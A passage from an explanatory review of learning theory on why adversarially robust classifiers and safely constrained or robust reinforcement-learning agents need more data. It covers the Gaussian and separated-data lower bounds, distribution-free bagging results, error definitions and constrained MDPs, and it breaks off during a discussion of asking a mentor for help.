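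Schmidt and colleagues compared these predictions with how neural networks behaved on three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, which let them see what happens when data is plentiful.

They used adversarial training, which is still a standard defence. At each training step, an attack searches for the change to each image that makes the network's loss as large as possible, and the network then trains on the altered image. The attack repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the loss, while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.

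The researchers trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of each collection, with each larger subset including the smaller ones. For each subset size and strength of attack at test time, they reported the best result across several strengths of attack used in training and, on SVHN, several network sizes. They aimed to measure the best performance possible with each amount of data, rather than the performance of one particular network.

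A large network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set learned to classify nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. On new images, it was right 87% of the time without an attack and only 47% with one. (The paper's text calls the 87% an error, but it is an accuracy.) The 47% was the best published result at the time, and later methods have raised it considerably. The drop from training images to new ones suggests that the network could represent a robust rule for its training images but had not learned one that worked as well on new images. On MNIST, by contrast, robust accuracy was about 90%, with little difference between training and test images.

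The SVHN curves most closely match the claim that robust classification needs more data. As the training set grew, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more images than reaching it without an attack.

These curves show how much data adversarial training needed, which is a weaker finding than the theorem, since some other method might need less. On MNIST, the researchers replaced the network's first layer with fixed filters that push each pixel towards black or white, much like the rounding in the Bernoulli model. The network then reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer images. Against alterations of up to a tenth of the brightness range, the filters gave nearly the best robustness then known, even without adversarial training. The original network could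 have learned such filters, so the change only reduced what it could represent. Much of the data it had appeared to need was therefore needed only to learn filters that the designers could have built in.

The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. A reviewer of Schmidt and colleagues' paper also mentioned experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, in which reducing pixels to a few fixed values had not improved robustness. The reviewer also doubted that the Bernoulli model fully explains MNIST, because the model treats pixels as independent, while the pixels of a real digit form strokes. So the experiments support the idea that the structure of the data matters, but they don't show that photographs resemble the Gaussian clouds.

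### When the classes are well apart

The Gaussian clouds overlap, at least slightly, but in many real tasks examples of different classes are never close together. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, show that robust classification can still need more examples than accurate classification when the classes are separated, at least for linear classifiers. They assume that some linear classifier makes no errors, even under attack.

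In this setting, the amount of data ordinary learning needs depends on the margin, the distance between the best linear boundary and the nearest data. Let ρ be the diameter of the data divided by the margin. With n examples, a standard method that picks the boundary with the largest margin has an expected standard error of order ρ²/n, regardless of the number of coordinates, d. But for every learner that outputs a linear classifier, there is a distribution with the same limit on ρ for which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. To reach error α, the learner needs about ρ²/α examples for accuracy and about d/α for robustness.

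In their construction, the data lie on d parallel line segments, each with a gap somewhere along it. Points on one side of the gap are negative and points on the other side are positive. A linear classifier is a flat boundary that crosses all the segments. It is accurate if it crosses each segment anywhere in the gap, but perfectly robust only if it crosses every gap exactly in the middle, because the gaps are only just wide enough for the permitted alterations.

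The learner therefore has to locate the edges of each gap precisely, and only examples close to the edges help. With n examples spread over d segments, it can locate a typical edge only to within a distance of order d/n, which leaves a similar share of the points open to attack.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed can be independent of d if the classes are further apart than the attack requires. They use a simple form of adversarial training that goes through the examples one at a time, finds the worst alteration of each for the current weights, and corrects the weights if they misclassify the altered example. Its expected robust error is of order ρ′²/n, where ρ′ is the counterpart of ρ when every data point is expanded to include its permitted alterations. Only the spare margin, meaning the separation beyond what the attack requires, counts in ρ′. Halving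 the spare margin therefore roughly quadruples the number of examples needed, and the guarantee disappears as the spare margin shrinks to zero.

This result is narrower than the Gaussian one because, although the theorem refers to every learning algorithm, the proof covers only those that output a linear classifier. The Bernoulli model shows that this restriction can matter a lot. The theorem also requires ρ to be above 20, which puts ρ² above 400, so even with favourable constants the gap appears only when d is in the hundreds or more. Within those limits, the theorem rules out the explanation that robustness needs more data only because the classes overlap.

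### Which forms of safety resemble the theorem

The Gaussian argument applies to a safety problem only if the evidence for the right answer is spread thinly over many features. Dan and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of clouds, both with noise of standard deviation 1 and a lowest possible error, without an adversary, of about one in a billion. In the first pair, every coordinate of the centre is 6/√d. In the second, one coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero. An adversary that can shift each coordinate by 6/√d can make the first pair of clouds coincide, so that no classifier does better than chance, even with unlimited data. If d is large, the same adversary can barely affect the one coordinate that matters in the second pair, and the best robust error stays at about one in a billion. A safety filter resembles the first pair more when it relies on thousands of weak statistical cues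 than when it checks a single decisive fact.

For robust learning to need more examples, ordinary learning also has to be easy for a reason that doesn't help robust learning. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume little more than that the probability of each label changes smoothly from one input to the next. Under this weak assumption, ordinary learning is already slow when there are many features, and an adversary doesn't slow it further. The adversary does add a separate error that depends on the size of the alterations. In the worst case, no amount of data removes this error, because it remains even with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, also found that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor,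 when the guarantee has to cover every possible distribution.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm might succeed on the centres that correspond to real images while failing on most others, and that the design of image networks already contains some such knowledge. A learner might also acquire it from other tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained on many two-cloud problems, each a random rotation of the same pair of clouds. It is then given a new problem, with a few ordinary labelled examples in its prompt. If its training included attacks, then as the number of examples grows, its robust error on the new problem approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach. If its training did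 not include attacks, it falls short even with unlimited problems and examples. Adversarial training on the earlier problems therefore removes the need for more on the new one, but robust prediction still takes more examples in the prompt than ordinary prediction does for the same excess error.

For safety, the most important requirement is that the classifier withstand every permitted alteration, including the worst. If the shifts in the worked example were random, with each coordinate equally likely to move up or down by 0.5, the effective noise would rise only from 50 to 50.0025, and the one-example classifier would still be wrong on about 0.003% of inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a related result for a specially constructed class of rules. Withstanding every alteration takes more data than ordinary learning, but withstanding all but a small share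 of them takes no more, however small that share is.

The closest real counterparts are therefore filters that face determined opponents, such as detectors of spam, malware or forbidden requests. These opponents can try many variants of a message and need only one to get through. The permitted alterations still differ, because rewording a request is not the same as shifting every coordinate by a small amount. The drone under a worst-case force also faces an adversary, but unlike a classifier, it can correct its course as it goes.

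The theorem also covers some cases without a human opponent. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the same proof works if the adversary moves the centres of the clouds, rather than individual inputs, by up to ε in each coordinate between training and use. A medical classifier might face something similar when a hospital's new scanner changes every image slightly in the same way. But the bound applies only if the change is close to the worst possible one, and a new scanner has no tendency to produce such a change.

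Accidental hazards fit the theorem less well, since nothing steers them towards the classifier's weak points. The pursuit of a wrong goal is a different problem, because more examples of the same situations need not rule out a proxy goal, whereas every example in the Gaussian model reduces the uncertainty about θ.

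## How far does the gap extend, and what removes it?

The Gaussian lower bound applies to one family of distributions. Learning theorists usually want a sample size that works for every distribution, and by that standard robustness needs no more examples than accuracy, up to a constant factor. Proofs of this appeared only in August and September 2026, and for the seven years before, the best known bound was exponential. The result depends on the definition of robust error. Under another common definition, some very simple rules provably take exponentially more examples to learn robustly.

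### A guarantee for every distribution

In the distribution-free setting, the learner knows a class of rules and the permitted alterations, but nothing about the distribution. Its robust error must come close to that of the best rule in the class. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning grows in proportion to the class's VC dimension, v.

Montasser and colleagues proved their impossibility result for proper learners using rules that err only on certain altered inputs. Suppose there are 30 possible inputs, each with its own set of altered versions, and the right answer is always "yes". For every choice of ten inputs, the class contains one rule that wrongly answers "no" on one altered version of each of the ten and correctly answers "yes" everywhere else. No two rules err on the same altered version, and every rule is correct on all unaltered inputs.

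Now suppose the data come from only 20 of the inputs, so that the rule with its holes in the other ten is perfectly robust. A proper learner with ten examples has seen at most ten inputs and must output a rule with ten holes. Holes in inputs that never occur would do no harm, but the learner can't tell those inputs from the ones it hasn't seen yet. On average over the possible choices of the 20 inputs, at least five of its holes fall on inputs that do occur, so the robust error averages at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every sample size into the single class on which every proper learner fails.

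A learner allowed to choose a predictor outside the class can solve the 30-input problem easily. No two rules in the class fail on the same altered input, so a majority vote of any three is right on every altered input.

Montasser and colleagues' general learner also relies on voting. It applies robust training, which looks for a rule that is right on every alteration of its examples, to many small subsets of the data. It then uses boosting, which gives more weight to inputs that earlier rules got wrong, until the majority vote is right on every alteration of every training example. This works for every class with a finite VC dimension and for any set of alterations. They prove that about v·v*/ε examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where v* is the dual VC dimension. The dual swaps the roles of inputs and rules, so v* is the largest number of rules for which the inputs can produce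 every possible pattern of answers. For linear classifiers v and v* are of similar size, but v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10, the bound could contain a factor of 20,470 where the ordinary bound has 10.

The lower bound they proved was much smaller. It uses the robust shattering dimension, which is roughly the number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way while giving the same answer across a whole set of alterations. It is never larger than v and can be far smaller. For example, if the adversary can turn any input into any other, an altered input carries no information, so only rules that always give the same answer are worth considering. If one of these rules is always correct, a single example is enough to find it, even when v is infinite.

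The amount of data needed could therefore lie anywhere between a lower bound no higher than the ordinary one and an upper bound that could be exponential in v. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) left the question open, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential.

### Why the exponential was unnecessary

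Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that if some rule in the class is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed is at most of order

(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound a little later. They also covered classes with no perfectly robust rule, where 1/ε² replaces 1/ε in the bound, as in ordinary learning. No bound that holds for every adversary can be lower than this by more than a constant factor, because the adversary might change nothing, and the problem is then ordinary learning.

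Both learners use bagging, which means training on many random samples of the data and taking a vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's simplest version, the learner runs robust training on every possible subset of its m examples, then gives each input the answer that most of the resulting rules give. To bound the error, they leave out one example at a time and check whether the vote trained on the rest is right on every alteration of the left-out example. For each of the q examples where the vote fails, they pick one altered input that it gets wrong.

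A run that included an example is right on all of that example's alterations, so only the runs that left it out can be wrong there. At least half of those runs, or a quarter of all runs, are wrong on the example's chosen altered input. So at least one run in 16 is wrong on a fifth or more of the q altered inputs. But a class with VC dimension v can produce only about (eq/v)^v different patterns of answers on q inputs, where e is 2.718…, so many of these runs must make exactly the same errors. Each of them must have left out every example on which it is wrong, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets leave out a given set of q/5 examples. That share is too small to account for so many runs unless q is at most 60v.

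The expected robust error on a new example is therefore at most about 60v/m. With v = 10, 60,000 examples are enough for an error of 1%, though far fewer would probably do, since the constant is a by-product of the counting. The number of permitted alterations doesn't appear in the bound.

The number of training runs can still grow exponentially with v. The learner doesn't have to try every subset, because a random selection of roughly v* subsets gives nearly the same vote. But Montasser proved that for some classes, no learner can succeed with fewer than v* runs of robust training, no matter how many examples it has or how it combines the results. In the worst case, that means 2,047 runs for v = 10 and about two million for v = 20. In ordinary learning, a vote of three runs is enough to reach the best possible sample size, up to a constant factor.

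In some cases, one run is enough. If each input has at most K permitted alterations, an earlier result that Montasser cites guarantees that a single run will succeed with about v·ln(K)/ε examples, ignoring other logarithmic factors. A million alterations would raise the requirement only about 14-fold. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would also help neural networks, whose robust error on new inputs can rise if adversarial training goes on for too long.

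All of this is consistent with the Gaussian result. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have a VC dimension of about d, so a guarantee that covers every distribution needs on the order of d examples, with or without an adversary. In the earlier case with a hundred million coordinates, one training example was enough for accuracy and about 112 were enough for robustness. Both numbers are far below the worst case, and the gap exists because the Gaussian distribution reduces the data needed for ordinary learning more than for robust learning. Natural data are also much easier to learn from than the worst case, so a similar gap could still exist for photographs or written requests.

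### Which answer counts as correct?

So far, robust error has meant that an adversary can alter the input so that the classifier's answer is wrong for the *original* input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, call this the corrupted-input definition. They study an alternative, the error-region definition, under which a classifier fails if the adversary can alter the input so that the classifier's answer is wrong for the *altered* input.

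Suppose a bank should flag transfers of 51 dollars or more, and every whole-dollar amount from 1 to 100 is equally likely. An adversary can change an amount by up to 5 dollars. A classifier that flags only transfers of 52 dollars or more misses the 51-dollar transfers, so its standard error (the error without an adversary) is 1%.

| | Corrupted-input error | Error-region error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule (flags from 51) | 10% | 0% |
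| Slightly wrong rule (flags from 52) | 10% | 11% |

Under the corrupted-input definition, even the correct rule fails on the ten amounts from 46 to 55, because the adversary can push them across the line. The slightly wrong rule also fails on ten amounts, so the learner gains nothing by locating the line exactly. Under the error-region definition, the correct rule never fails, while the slightly wrong rule fails on the 11 amounts from which the adversary can reach 51.

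If the adversary could change any amount to any other, the definitions would differ even more. No classifier could have a corrupted-input error below 50%, and one that always gave the same answer would reach 50% without any data. But under the error-region definition, a classifier with a single mistake anywhere would have a robust error of 100%, so the learner would have to find the rule exactly.

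The two definitions agree whenever the permitted alterations never change the right answer. Diochnos and colleagues note that this is usually true of small changes to images or voice recordings.

### Exponential lower bounds under the second definition

In high dimensions, an adversary can reach even a small error region from almost any input. For example, if a set contains 1% of all 1,000-bit strings, a standard inequality shows that at least 99% of all strings are within 96 bit flips of that set. So a classifier that is wrong on 1% of strings could have an error-region robust error of 99%.

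To be robust, a learner therefore has to make its ordinary error exponentially small, which generally takes exponentially many examples. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for learning half-spaces (rules with a flat boundary) in several natural high-dimensional spaces, even though the adversary's changes are small compared with the typical size of an input. Without an adversary, the number of examples grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) gives their bound as 2^Ω(b²/n) for strings of n bits, of which the adversary can flip b. This bound becomes large only when b is well above √n.

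*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves a bound that matters for much smaller attacks. It applies to monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Learning these rules robustly takes at least on the order of 2^b examples, even when all strings are equally likely.

Suppose the list contains 40 of the 1,000 bits. Only about one random string in a trillion has all 40 set to 1, so a classifier that always answers "no" is almost perfectly accurate. A learner with a million examples will almost certainly see only "no" examples and be unable to tell which 40 bits matter. But about 56% of random strings already have at least 20 of those bits set to 1. An adversary who can flip 20 bits can turn each of these into a string whose right answer is "yes", so the classifier's robust error is about 56%.

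The obstacle disappears for weak enough adversaries. If b grows only with the logarithm of n, 2^b grows polynomially. Gourdeau shows that a polynomial number of examples is then enough for monotone conjunctions, and for some richer classes called decision lists, as long as similar inputs have similar probabilities. Without some such condition on the distribution, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable under this definition, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Roughly speaking, a distribution can put all its inputs next to a region that never appears in the data, so the learner gets no examples of the right answers there, but the adversary can still move inputs into it. Under the corrupted-input definition, by contrast, every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable against every adversary.

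The right definition for a safety problem depends on whether the alteration changes what the system should do. A forbidden request is still forbidden when it is reworded to disguise it, so the original label still applies. But if a small change to a command would make it delete the wrong files, the system should respond to the command it actually received, so the error-region definition and its lower bounds apply.

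### Unlabelled inputs can replace labels

In the Gaussian model, ordinary accuracy takes so few labelled examples that a learner can label the rest of its training data itself. In the example with a hundred million coordinates, a classifier trained on one labelled example can label 111 more inputs with a better than 99% chance of getting them all right. This gives the learner the 112 examples it needs for robustness, only one of which had to come with a label.

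This method is called self-training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model it reaches high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary learning needs. For CIFAR-10, they used a first classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled images from a much larger collection, then applied adversarial training to these and the original 50,000 images. Robust accuracy exceeded the best earlier results by more than five percentage points. On SVHN, using the dataset's large extra training set without its labels helped almost as much as using it with them. The method requires a reasonably accurate first classifier and unlabelled inputs similar to those the system will receive in use.

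*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) extended the idea to every distribution. If a learner has about as many unlabelled inputs as robust learning would otherwise need labelled ones, the number of labels it needs depends on a quantity that can be smaller than v. This quantity is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every pattern of labels while giving the same answer across all of each input's alterations. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, the quantity is at most 1, however large v is. Ordinary distribution-free learning offers no comparable saving, because the quantity equals v when there are no alterations.

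### Withstanding most alterations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the requirement that a classifier withstand every alteration. They choose a probability distribution over the alterations, such as the uniform one, and count an input as an error only if more than a share ρ of its alterations fool the classifier. In symbols, the learner minimises

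P[ P_δ[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ ],

where the inner probability is over random alterations δ and the outer one is over inputs. Setting ρ to 0.01 requires the classifier to withstand 99% of alterations.

The rules with hidden holes show how this can reduce the data needed. If each hole is a single point among infinitely many equally likely alterations, its share of them is zero, so every rule in the class passes the relaxed test. A similar effect is behind the theorem in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. For the class built there, the VC dimension that matters for robust training exceeds any chosen number when ρ = 0, but falls to 1 once ρ passes a small threshold.

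This doesn't extend to every relaxation. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that a finite VC dimension is still not enough for proper learning under another natural relaxation. The bagging results also make relaxation less necessary, since a voting learner needs no extra examples even to withstand every alteration. Relaxation now mainly benefits learners that must output a single rule from the class or can't do many training runs.

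In experiments on CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues' method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when the goal was to withstand 99% of alterations. Withstanding 99% may be enough for accidental changes such as sensor noise, but even an attacker who tries alterations at random has a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts.

### Learning from an attacker's examples

A successful attack also gives the learner information by revealing a mistake. Once a classifier's error rate is down to one in a million, only about one random example in a million shows the learner where it is still wrong, while an attacker who reliably finds mistakes supplies one with every attack. In a two-class problem, the learner also gets the correct label, since it is the one the classifier didn't give.

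In *Adversarial Robustness*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) use this to design a learner that needs far fewer examples to reach a low standard error. The usual bound is of order v/ε examples, while theirs is of order v multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). If ε is one in a million, 1/ε is a million, but the base-2 logarithm of 1/ε is about 20, and even its cube is only about 8,000. The learner uses boosting to combine classifiers trained on successive batches of mistakes.

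The theorem assumes a "strong adversary", an attacker that may alter inputs without restriction but must sample the classifier's errors in proportion to how often each would occur naturally. A real attacker may instead reuse one trick that works, which reveals little about the classifier's other errors. The learner must also occasionally show the attacker modified versions of its current classifier, so ordinary attacks on a deployed model don't provide everything the learner needs.

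With probability at least two thirds, either the learner reaches the target error or the attacker is not strong against at least one of the classifiers it faces. Głuch and Urbanke think the second outcome could be used for defence. If the attacker's examples are not representative, they have some pattern that a detector might learn to recognise. But Głuch and Urbanke do not have such a detector, and a low standard error does not by itself guarantee protection against attacks.

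Gourdeau's results show which kinds of extra information help under the error-region definition. If the learner can ask for the correct label of any input close to a training example, learning monotone conjunctions still takes a number of examples or questions exponential in b. Another option is to let the learner propose a classifier and ask whether that classifier makes any mistake within a given distance of a training example, receiving a counterexample if it does. This makes robust learning possible for every distribution, at least for certain classes, if the distance equals the adversary's reach, but robust learning remains impossible for a wide variety of classes if the distance is any shorter. A search for failures therefore can't provide this guarantee if it doesn't extend as far as real attackers can reach.

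### When the model is too small

The distribution-free guarantee compares the learner with the best rule in its class, so it is of little use if the class contains no robust rule. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network may need to be enormously larger to represent a robust rule than an accurate one.

Their construction can be pictured as data points with ten coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The first nine coordinates place each point on a grid with five positions per coordinate, so there are 5^9 (nearly two million) possible places. The tenth is slightly above one half for positive points and slightly below it for negative points. A linear classifier that uses only the tenth coordinate is perfectly accurate.

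An adversary who can shift each coordinate by a little less than 0.1 can set the tenth coordinate to exactly one half. The other nine still identify the place, because neighbouring places are 0.2 apart, so a perfectly robust rule exists. But that rule has to store the right label for every place, and a small network can't do this if the labels follow no pattern. Li and colleagues prove that for some labelling, every network below a certain size has a robust error above a fixed constant, and that this size grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. More data can't help a network below that size, because it can't represent a good enough rule.

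In this construction, a huge network wouldn't remove the need for data either. Once the adversary has hidden the tenth coordinate, the learner can't infer the label of a place it hasn't seen, so it needs examples from most of the two million places. Without an adversary, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates. This is consistent with the distribution-free result, since the class that contains all the robust rules has a much higher VC dimension than the class of linear classifiers.

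A network can need far more parameters to withstand attacks on new examples than on its training examples. For N well-separated training examples with d coordinates each, about N·d parameters are enough to withstand every attack on those examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues conjecture that this difference explains why adversarially trained networks do so much worse under attack on new images than on their training images.

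The theorem doesn't establish that, because it concerns the worst possible labelling, in which neighbouring points can have unrelated labels. Real photographs that are close to each other mostly show the same thing. The bound also depends heavily on the number of coordinates. Ignoring a constant, it requires only about 11 parameters for ten coordinates, but around 10^91 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. MNIST digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, however, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers can describe them. For data of this kind, they show that the required size is exponential in roughly the smaller number of dimensions, and that in the worst case it can't be much lower.

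| Setting | Resource | Size of the gap | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds, d coordinates | Labelled examples | From one to order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors | Self-training removes the need for extra labels, but not for extra inputs |
| Every distribution, corrupted-input error, any learner (Hanneke and Shaeiri; Montasser) | Examples | At most a constant factor | – |
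| The same, but the learner must output a rule from the class (Montasser and colleagues) | Examples | Can be infinite | Voting; for some classes, ignoring a small share of alterations |
| The same, with voting allowed (Montasser) | Runs of robust training | From three to as many as 2^(v+1) − 1 | A class with a small dual VC dimension, or few alterations per input |
| Monotone conjunctions, error-region error, b bit flips (Gourdeau) | Examples | At least order 2^b | A very small b, or a search for mistakes that reaches as far as the adversary |
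| Separated classes, d coordinates (Li and colleagues) | Network parameters | From order d to exponential in d | Data that vary in few dimensions reduce it |

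## Does learning to act safely in one environment take more experience?

The theorems so far concern systems that give one answer at a time. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. This total can't exceed H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. H, the effective horizon, is also roughly how many steps ahead the agent needs to consider.

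The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. In the simplest setting, it has a simulator and can try any action in any state as often as it likes. To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best, it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For a delivery robot with 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, that is 2 million samples. This figure and the similar ones below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparing requirements.

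### Staying within a limit

A constrained MDP adds a second reward for safety and requires its expected total to reach a threshold. For example, the robot might get one safety point for every step on which it stays at least a metre from people, and have to average at least 9 points out of 10. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares two versions of this problem. The relaxed version allows the learned policy to miss the threshold by up to ε, while the strict version requires the policy to meet it. In both, the policy must earn within ε of the best task reward available to any policy that meets the threshold.

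The relaxed version takes on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, the same as a problem with no constraint. The learner uses its samples to estimate the transition probabilities, and a model that predicts task reward accurately enough also predicts the safety score accurately enough. The learner then gives the safety score a weight, adds the weighted score to the task reward, and finds the best policy for the total. If that policy falls short of the safety threshold, the learner raises the weight; otherwise, it lowers it. After many rounds, it outputs a random mixture of the policies it found.

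The strict version takes on the order of

SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

samples, where ζ is the slack in the constraint, meaning the amount by which the safest possible policy exceeds the threshold. If the safest policy for the robot scores 9.5, the slack is 0.5 and the learner needs 800 million samples, 400 times as many as before. If the safest policy scores only 9.1, it needs 20 billion. The ratio between the two versions is (H/ζ)².

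The slack matters because the learner has to leave a safety margin for errors in its model. Suppose it aims for a score of 9 + Δ instead of 9. One way to gain the extra Δ points is to follow the safest policy in some runs. That policy scores only ζ points above 9, so the learner must follow it in a share Δ/ζ of runs, and each of those runs could give up as much as H in task reward. To keep the expected loss below ε, the margin Δ can be at most εζ/H. With ε = ζ = 0.5 and H = 10, that is 0.025. The learner therefore has to estimate safety scores 20 times more precisely than in the relaxed version, which takes 400 times as many samples.

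Vaswani and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs this much experience. Their proof uses a family of environments that differ in a single transition probability, where a tiny error in estimating the safety score can make the best policy look forbidden. The two versions of the problem therefore differ in how much experience they require in the worst case.

But most of the extra data is needed for task reward. A learner that only had to meet the threshold could ignore the task and look for any policy within 0.5 of the safest, which is an ordinary learning problem and takes about 2 million samples. The other 798 million are needed to meet the threshold exactly while also earning almost as much reward as possible. Developers who can accept a less productive robot don't need them.

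The constraint also applies to an average over runs, so a result of "no violation" can include individual runs that miss the limit. A robot that scores 5 on one run in twenty and 9.42 on the others averages 9.2 and passes.

Later work has found the same dependence on slack in other settings. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, removed the simulator, so the agent must learn from whole episodes of H steps. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they aren't. The zero-violation guarantee covers the agent's final policy, not every episode during learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an upper bound that also grows with 1/ζ² for agents judged by their long-run average reward. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs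 with a Generative Model* (2025) obtains its strict guarantee by running the relaxed method with ε multiplied by a factor proportional to ζ/H, the same calculation as for the robot.

### When the real environment differs from the simulator

Real floors may be more slippery than the simulated ones a robot was trained on. A robust MDP accounts for such differences by scoring a policy on its value in the worst environment within some distance σ of the simulated one. An imagined adversary picks the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, while the learner still gets samples only from the simulator. As with robust classification, one might expect learning a robust policy to take more data than learning an ordinary one.

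Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can need more or less, depending on how one measures distance. Under total variation distance, an adversary with σ = 0.5 can move up to half of the probability from some outcomes to others. The learner then needs on the order of

SAH² / (ε² max{1/H, σ})

samples. This never exceeds the ordinary requirement, and for the delivery robot with σ = 0.5 it comes to 400,000 instead of 2 million.

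Learning is easier here because the adversary makes the states closer in value, which leaves less variation to estimate. At every step, it can send the robot to the worst state with probability σ, whatever the robot does, so the advantage of being in a good state doesn't last long. With σ = 0.5, the values of the best and worst states can differ by at most 2.2, compared with up to 10 in the ordinary problem.

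This comparison permits an error of 0.5 in both problems, which favours the robust learner. That error is 5% of the ordinary learner's range of 10 but 23% of the robust learner's range of 2.2. If both had to come within 5% of their range, the robust learner would need about 8 million samples, four times as many as the ordinary one. So robustness needs less data for a fixed loss of reward, but not if people care about how well the agent distinguishes good situations from bad ones.

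The other measure is the χ² divergence, which squares the relative change in each outcome's probability and averages the squares, weighted by the original probabilities. For σ around 1, Shi and colleagues proved that robust learning takes on the order of SAH⁴/ε² samples, which is H times the ordinary requirement. The robot would need 20 million samples. As σ becomes very large, the requirement grows without limit.

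The difference comes from rare events. Suppose an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a fall. Under χ² divergence with σ = 1, the adversary can raise this chance to about 1%. If the true chance were four in 10,000, the adversary could raise it to about 2%. The learner therefore has to tell apart two tiny probabilities to know the worst case. Under total variation with σ = 0.1, the worst case would be about 10% either way, so the exact probability hardly matters.

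Neither measure is the right choice in every case. Unlike the χ² adversary, the total variation adversary can add outcomes that the simulator never produces, so it seems more appropriate if the simulator may leave out whole kinds of hazard. However, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that under total variation, the sample requirement for agents judged by long-run averages gains an extra term that grows with σ once the permitted error is small.

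### When one mistake is final

All of these learners can fail while they learn, because they crash in a simulator or start again in the next episode. A learner with no simulator and no fresh start can't rely on trial and error. Suppose it has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The learner can get data about an action only by trying it, and by then the data is useless because the outcome is permanent.

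Standard guarantees for online learning, where an agent has to perform while it learns, hide this problem because they only ensure that the agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can meet them after any number of disasters, provided it can recover from each one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the average with a stricter goal and lets the agent ask a mentor for help, such as a human driver who can take over. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then demonstrates what to do. The payoff for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of all the payoffs. A payoff of 0.999 on every step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes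 the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The goal is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. They divide the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own right action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks in at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there. In their construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

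Three assumptions make the goal achievable:

- A mentor is available whenever the agent asks. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is worth little unless the mentor is almost always safe.
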